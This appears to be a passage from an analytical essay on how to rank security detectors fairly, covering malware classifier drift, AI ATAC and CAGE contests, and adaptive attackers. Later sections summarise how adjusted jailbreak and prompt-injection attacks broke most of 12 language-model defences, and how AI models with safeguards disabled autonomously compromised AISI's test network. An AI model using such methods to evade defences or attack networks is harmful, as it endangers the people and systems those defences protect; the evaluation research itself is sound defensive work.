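The passage of time seems to change scores more than it changes the order, at least among similar detectors. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected over a million Android apps dated from 2013 to 2025. They trained four standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, then tested them on other apps from those years and on later ones. The table shows F1 as a percentage:

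| Classifier | 2013–2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 97.5 | 59.5 | 47.2 |
| Neural network | 97.2 | 56.6 | 47.6 |
| XGBoost | 97.1 | 55.8 | 42.8 |
| Support vector machine | 95.0 | 52.9 | 41.9 |

All four detectors lost more than half of their F1 score, mainly because they missed more malware. LightGBM missed under 2% of malicious apps from the training years but 64% of those from 2018 onwards. The ranking barely changed, with only the top two swapping places. The 0.4-point gap between them means little because scores varied by more than 20 points across years and repeated runs.

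The four classifiers' ranking may have stayed stable because their inputs were similar. All four learned from the same apps and used the same 4,561 features, such as the permissions an app requests, so when malware authors changed those features, every classifier lost the same information. The car detectors examined different aspects of the traffic, and their ranking changed much more. The products in the Navy's first contest were more like the car detectors, since some could handle PDFs and others caught none.

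Haque and colleagues also never retrained their classifiers, whereas vendors update commercial products. A buyer who keeps a product for three years depends on how well the vendor maintains it, and a one-week contest can't measure that. A product that came second may be the better choice by the second year if its vendor updates it quickly.

Losses are smaller over shorter periods. *AsmRAG* (2026) compared its detector, which uses a language model to find code resembling known malware, with two older detectors on files from June 2023 to December 2024, divided into four groups by date. AsmRAG's F1 fell from 0.968 in the first group to 0.951 in the last, while those of the older detectors fell from 0.948 to 0.905 and from 0.932 to 0.898. The three detectors ranked in the same order in all four groups, although the gap between the two older ones shrank from 0.016 to 0.007. AsmRAG's developers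 had a stake in its lead, but not in the order of the other two.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) assembled 3.2 million files and trained a classifier on 52 weeks of them. On files from the next 12 weeks, the classifier caught 94.5% of the malware while flagging 1% of the benign files, so a few weeks' delay did little harm. When the malware in the test was instead 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had detected at first, the classifier's average precision across all levels of recall fell from 0.997 to 0.572. This was partly because malware made up about 2% of the test files, down from 50%. But in a third test, on malware families absent from the training files, malware made up less than 1% of the files and the score was still 0.899. Files that had already evaded antivirus products were evidently harder to detect than new families.

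These results come from one type of model, so they mostly show how scores change, but they include one small test of whether a ranking holds. Joyce and colleagues compared a general classifier, trained on six file formats, with specialists trained on one format each. All six specialists were slightly ahead on ordinary test files. On evasive files, five stayed ahead, but the Android specialist fell to 0.24 against the general classifier's 0.76. The Android specialist still led on AUC, by 0.91 to 0.87, so which classifier better detects evasive Android malware depends on the measure.

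### What Oak Ridge's two studies agree on

The earlier test by Bridges and Oesch used 3,536 files, 2,554 of them malicious. Comparing its results with those of the Navy's first contest shows which findings hold when the files and products change.

The general findings held across the earlier study and *AI ATAC 1*. Every product in both studies had a precision of at least 95%, but recall was low, at 34% to 55% in the earlier study and 45% to 65% for the endpoint products in *AI ATAC 1*. ML-based products did better on zero-day samples in both, though the studies shared some of the files. Both studies also found large blind spots. In the earlier study, the ML-based endpoint detector caught none of the malicious PDFs, Office documents or Java archives.

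In the earlier study, similar overall scores also hid opposite strengths. The two endpoint detectors had almost the same recall, 33.9% for the ML-based one and 34.2% for the signature-based one. But the ML-based detector caught 82% of the public Windows programs and no Office documents, while the signature-based detector caught 37% of the programs and 78% of the documents. A buyer could have good reason to strongly prefer either product, depending on what the network receives.

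The exact scores did not carry over from one study to the other. One network detector was in both studies, and its recall rose from 54% to 79%. With the earlier study's mix of file types, its later recall would have been about 70%, assuming that it still missed every polyglot file. The easier mix therefore accounts for about 9 of the 25 points. The other 16 could come from a newer version of the product, different samples, or the way the files were sent, since the earlier study sent some over protocols on which the detector did badly.

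Because the vendors are anonymous, readers can't tell whether any endpoint products took part in both studies. The studies therefore support general statements about detectors, but they can't show whether particular products would rank in the same order twice.

### Near-perfect scores from commercial laboratories

Commercial laboratories report much better results. In AV-Test's April 2022 test, three products scored 5.5 out of 6 for protection and the rest scored 6. *AI ATAC 1* also cites early 2022 results from another company, SE Labs, in which about ten products were more than 99% accurate in most tests. Bridges and Oesch doubted that such tests were hard enough to tell products apart.

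Suppose two products examine the same 1,000 malicious files, and one misses two while the other misses five different ones. If the products were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. To rank products this close, a laboratory needs many more files or harder ones.

EMBER2024's evasive files are harder to detect and useful for comparing new classifiers, but they are by definition files that the antivirus products on VirusTotal missed. A contest that used them would put those products at a disadvantage against newcomers, which might have missed a different set of files.

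The commercial scores may still be accurate estimates of protection, because the Navy tested its products offline and perhaps on unusually difficult files. A home user who is always online may get protection closer to the commercial scores, while an isolated military network may do no better than the Navy's results. An organisation can use either set of scores to estimate how much malware it will miss only if its own conditions resemble those of the test.

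### Whether a limited ranking is better than vendor claims

Defenders of contests can accept these limits and still argue that a ranking is better evidence than a vendor's promise. A vendor can choose the test that suits its product and leave out the others. Lippmann and colleagues warned that installing a detector without careful evaluation could do harm, because people might relax their guard because of unproven assumptions. Even McHugh called the DARPA project the only large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation that he knew of, and accepted that it allowed a rough comparison.

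The reply is persuasive about measurements. It took independent tests to reveal that prominent detectors ignored whole file types, which a buyer probably wouldn't learn from an advertisement. Contests also give vendors a reason to fix such gaps.

A single overall ranking may not hold on another network. For a network that received only Windows malware, choosing the product with the higher overall recall in *AI ATAC 1* would pick the worse of two products in 10 out of 15 pairs, which is worse than choosing at random. That is an extreme case, and the order seems fairly reliable among similar detectors tested a year or two apart. But a buyer who sees only the order can't tell which situation applies.

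Results for each kind of input are much more useful. Tools 1 and 2 caught none of the 3,977 malicious PDFs in the Navy's test, which is good evidence against relying on those versions to screen PDFs offline, whatever else the network carries. A buyer can also weight the results by its own mix of files, then try the two or three most promising products on its own network. The trial can be short if it is mainly meant to count false alarms, because ordinary traffic produces those every day, while attacks may be too rare to measure recall.

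## Fixed inputs and attackers who respond

A detector can also change the attacks its network receives, because an attacker whose intrusion is blocked may try something else. A mirrored workload can't reproduce this, since an attacker who adapted to one tool would give it a different test from the others. To give every tool the same inputs, the organiser must fix them in advance or generate them by a process, such as a random draw, that doesn't depend on how the tools respond.

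### How adjustment can change the winner

Suppose detector A flags 95% of a fixed set of attacks and detector B flags 80%. Attackers may then alter each attack that failed and try again. A relies on details that are easy to change, so each altered version has a 15% chance of getting past it. B relies on behaviour that the attack needs in order to work, so each altered version has only a 2% chance. If the attempts are independent, the share of attacks that a detector still stops after m further attempts is:

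share stopped = recall on the fixed attacks × (1 − chance per attempt)^m

| Further attempts per attack | Stopped by A | Stopped by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 80% |
| 1 | 81% | 78% |
| 2 | 69% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 65% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 29% |

A leads by 15 percentage points on the fixed test but falls behind after two further attempts. Testing more fixed attacks would only make the first row more precise.

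The first row may still be the right one for some buyers, because criminals who send the same malware to thousands of organisations have little reason to adjust it for any one of them. The lower rows matter more for a company that an attacker has singled out, since that attacker will keep trying. Winning a contest could also make the lower rows more relevant to a detector, because if the win increases sales, attackers have more reason to work on getting past it.

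### Three ways to supply the attacks

| Design | What is the same for every tool | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded or mirrored attacks | Every input | Nothing, but attackers never respond |
| Attackers assigned to each tool with equal budgets | The attackers' time, money and information | The attacks and the attackers' skill |
| Entrants who attack one another | The rules | The attacks, the opponents and the effort they spend on each tool |

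The Navy's first two contests used the first design, which is good at detecting small differences but can't fully test tools that block traffic.

In the second design, the organiser gives up identical attacks and tries to make the attackers equally capable, which is hard with people. Suppose that the success rates of human teams typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, and that two teams attack each product. The choice of teams alone would then give the difference between two products a standard error of 10 points, and asking the same teams for more attacks would not reduce it. The organiser could have every team attack every product, but the teams would learn as they went, so the last product would face more experienced attackers than the first.

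An AI attacker removes much of this difficulty because the organiser can start a fresh copy for each product, with no memory of the others. Each product then faces the same attacker rather than the same attacks. But that attacker may still test one product better than another, just as a lock-picking expert is a better test of a lock than of an alarm.

The third design uses the entrants' ingenuity and costs the organiser less. Its weakness, which showed in the Cyber Grand Challenge final, is that each system faces a different set of opponents. Contests for evading malware detectors had a related problem. In 2019 the security company Endgame and two partners gave entrants 50 malicious Windows programs and three ML-based detectors, and asked them to alter the programs so that they evaded the detectors but still worked. The following year, Microsoft, CUJO AI and others added a round for defenders,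 who submitted detectors that had to keep their false positive rate below 1%. Other entrants attacked these detectors, and the one with the fewest successful evasions won.

The limit on false positives was essential because a detector that flagged everything would otherwise have been unbeatable. Attackers could choose which detectors to work on. They earned points for each program they got past each detector, so they had reason to start with the detectors that looked easiest. A low number of evasions might therefore mean either that a detector was strong or that attackers gave up on it early.

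Both designs with live attackers also make the ground truth harder to establish. Altering a malicious program can break it, and a detector that passes a broken program has made no mistake. The organiser therefore has to check that each program that evades detection still works, whereas a fixed set of files needs labelling only once.

### The CAGE challenges

The CAGE challenges are contests for autonomous programs that defend a simulated network by removing intruders and restoring machines. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that entrants build the defender and the organisers supply the attackers. Both run in a shared simulator called CybORG.

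This falls between fixed and adaptive testing. The attacker follows the same rules against every defender, but its next move depends on the state of the network, which the defender changes. If a defender restores a compromised machine, the attacker must break in again. Otherwise, it can move on. But the attacker never learns how a particular defender behaves and adapts its methods accordingly.

Defenders could therefore adapt to attackers that would not adapt in return. In an early challenge, each defender played against three attackers. One headed straight for an important server, one explored the network more widely and one did nothing. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the winner of the first challenge trained one policy against each of the two active attackers and a third policy to choose between them. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a winning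 entry's results over 1,000 games of each kind. The entry's average score was never worse than −8.09, in a game where the defender loses 10 points for every step that an operational server is compromised. This excellent result against those attackers is weak evidence of how the entry would perform against others.

The simulator also affected the results. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that several of the defender's actions in the second challenge didn't work as intended, which probably influenced entrants' strategies.

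In the fourth challenge, CAGE 4, a team of agents defends a larger network. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) examined its scoring in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* by rerunning two leading defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, on the same 100 starting scenarios. Defenders like KEEP choose their actions partly at random, so their games can differ even when the starting scenario is the same. These choices and their consequences accounted for 88.9% of the variation in KEEP's results, and the scenario accounted for 11.1%.

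Sharing scenarios therefore improves statistical precision much less than sharing files does. In the earlier example of two file detectors, using the same files improved precision as much as having ten times as many. For two defenders as variable as KEEP, using the same scenarios improves it only as much as playing about 12% more games. The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard are 4.65 points apart, but Rice and colleagues found that two runs of the identical KEEP policy could differ by 14.9. If both leaders vary as much as KEEP, each would have to play about 1,400 games for a 4.65-point gap to be significant at the usual 5% level.

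Much of the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert also comes from a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. A defender loses one point each time it orders a machine restored from a clean copy. KEEP gives about 77 such orders per game and H-MARL Expert gives 37, which accounts for 40 of the 51 points between them. The simulator deducts the point even when it silently discards the order because an agent is still busy with its last action. Both defenders check whether an agent is busy, but the challenge's documented observations don't include that signal. KEEP lost another 100 points per game when Rice and colleagues switched off its check, so an entrant who relied on the documentation could score badly for reasons unrelated to defence.

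### Defenders against attackers trained to beat them

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, replaced the standard CAGE 4 attacker with ones that language models designed. They trained a small model separately against each of four defenders, for the same number of training steps, so their experiment comes close to the equal-budget design. They also tried the same model without training, and an attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful actions. The table shows each defender's average score, where numbers closer to zero are better:

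| Defender | Standard attacker | Untrained language model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −598 | −272 | −850 |
| MARL | −171 | −436 | −262 | −1,717 |
| KEEP | −202 | −499 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL with a learned coordinator | −941 | −1,701 | −315 | −2,242 |

The strongest attacker multiplied H-MARL Expert's losses by six and KEEP's by ten, yet the four defenders finished in the same order as against the standard attacker. Scores against the standard attacker were therefore a poor guide to how much each defender would lose to a determined opponent. Rice and colleagues found something similar with a more aggressive attacker that they wrote by hand. Both of their defenders lost about six times as much, and H-MARL Expert stayed ahead.

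The order did change against the untrained model, where H-MARL Expert fell from first to third. Masukawa and colleagues excluded the untrained model's failed programs from these scores, so this comparison is less complete than the one for the trained model. But the gap between H-MARL Expert and MARL was 162 points, far more than the variation between repeated runs.

Equal training budgets don't ensure equally good attacks. The ordinary reinforcement learning attacker trained specifically against the last defender in the table, yet did only a third as much damage as the standard attacker. A contest that used it would have made this defender look about as good as KEEP. An organiser should therefore run several kinds of attacker against each product and count only the most damaging. Under that rule, the trained language model's attacks would determine all four scores here.

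### Detectors for attacks on language models

In these simulated networks the order mostly survived, but a test can also fail to produce an order at all. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce forbidden material, and others to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email.

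Most developers of the 12 defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested against fixed sets of known attacks. When Nasr and colleagues adjusted their attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Against one, the attackers' success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Four of the 12 were detectors that screen a model's inputs or outputs. Adjusted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these, and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard.

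A contest would have produced many near-ties, with high scores on the fixed attacks and low scores on the adjusted ones. The researchers warn that their figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't necessarily make it the best of the detectors. They followed each defence's original test procedure and chose whichever attack they expected to work best, which is the right way to find out whether a defence can be broken. To rank the defences, they would have had to spend equal effort on each and test them all on the same tasks.

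An attack's success depends on what the attacker knows as well as how much effort they make. Against a defence called MELON, automated attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Contest organisers would have to decide whether to give attackers the same information about every product. If they don't, a product with published code could lose to a weaker one whose maker keeps its workings secret. Military buyers might want to assume that an attacker will eventually learn how a product works, while a small business might not.

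In 2025, people were still better than automated attackers at getting past defences. On a selected set of tasks and defences, participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The budgets weren't equal, since many people took part, but the results suggest that an organiser who relied only on automated attackers would overrate some products.

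### What automated attackers cost in 2026

A year later, automated attackers were far more capable, at least against networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

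At these prices, a government could afford to attack a dozen products separately. If one product stops 60% of attacks and another stops 40%, an organiser would need about 95 runs against each to have an 80% chance of showing that the first is better. For 12 products, that makes 1,140 runs, or about $190,000 at $168 each. With 50 copies of the network running at once, the runs would take about 15 days. A good detector would probably make attacks longer and more expensive, but even at $500 a run the total would be $570,000, not much more than the $500,000 prize in the Navy's second contest. To distinguish products that stop 55% and 45% of attacks, the organiser would need about four times as many runs.

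Besides paying the models' fees, an organiser would have to build the test. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The organiser would also need access to a model without its usual safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that OpenAI offers its more permissive version only to approved security users, so a government institute could run such a contest more easily than a private laboratory.

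Choosing the attacker would be harder than paying for it. The same network looked fully secure against GPT-5.6 Sol and defenceless against either Astra model. If a dozen products gave similar results, they would all tie at 100% in a contest with Sol and at zero in one with Astra. The organiser could separate them by limiting the spending on each attack. With a limit of $168, about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy would have succeeded. But the ranking might then depend on the limit, as it did for detectors A and B, so the organiser should publish each product's results at several limits.

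Errors in the test are also more serious when the attacker can exploit them. A faulty router setting in Zero Energy gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. In a mirrored test, such a fault would at least affect every product in the same way, but in an equal-budget contest, the attacker might find it while attacking one product and not another.

The AISI result provides no evidence about how well detectors work against these models, because the range had no active defenders. Zorz reports that its machines ran automated protection software, but no human or AI responded to alerts. The attack would still have succeeded if a detector had raised an alert at every step. In July 2026, AISI had listed active defenders and penalties for triggering alerts among the features its ranges lacked.

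To turn such a range into a detector contest, an organiser could apply the same rule to every product's alerts, for example by disconnecting any machine that a detector flags. The range would also need ordinary users. Zero Energy had none, so a detector that flagged everything would have stopped every attack and disrupted nobody's work. To measure false positive rates, the organiser could record ordinary activity once and give every detector the same recording, then measure recall separately with attackers who respond.
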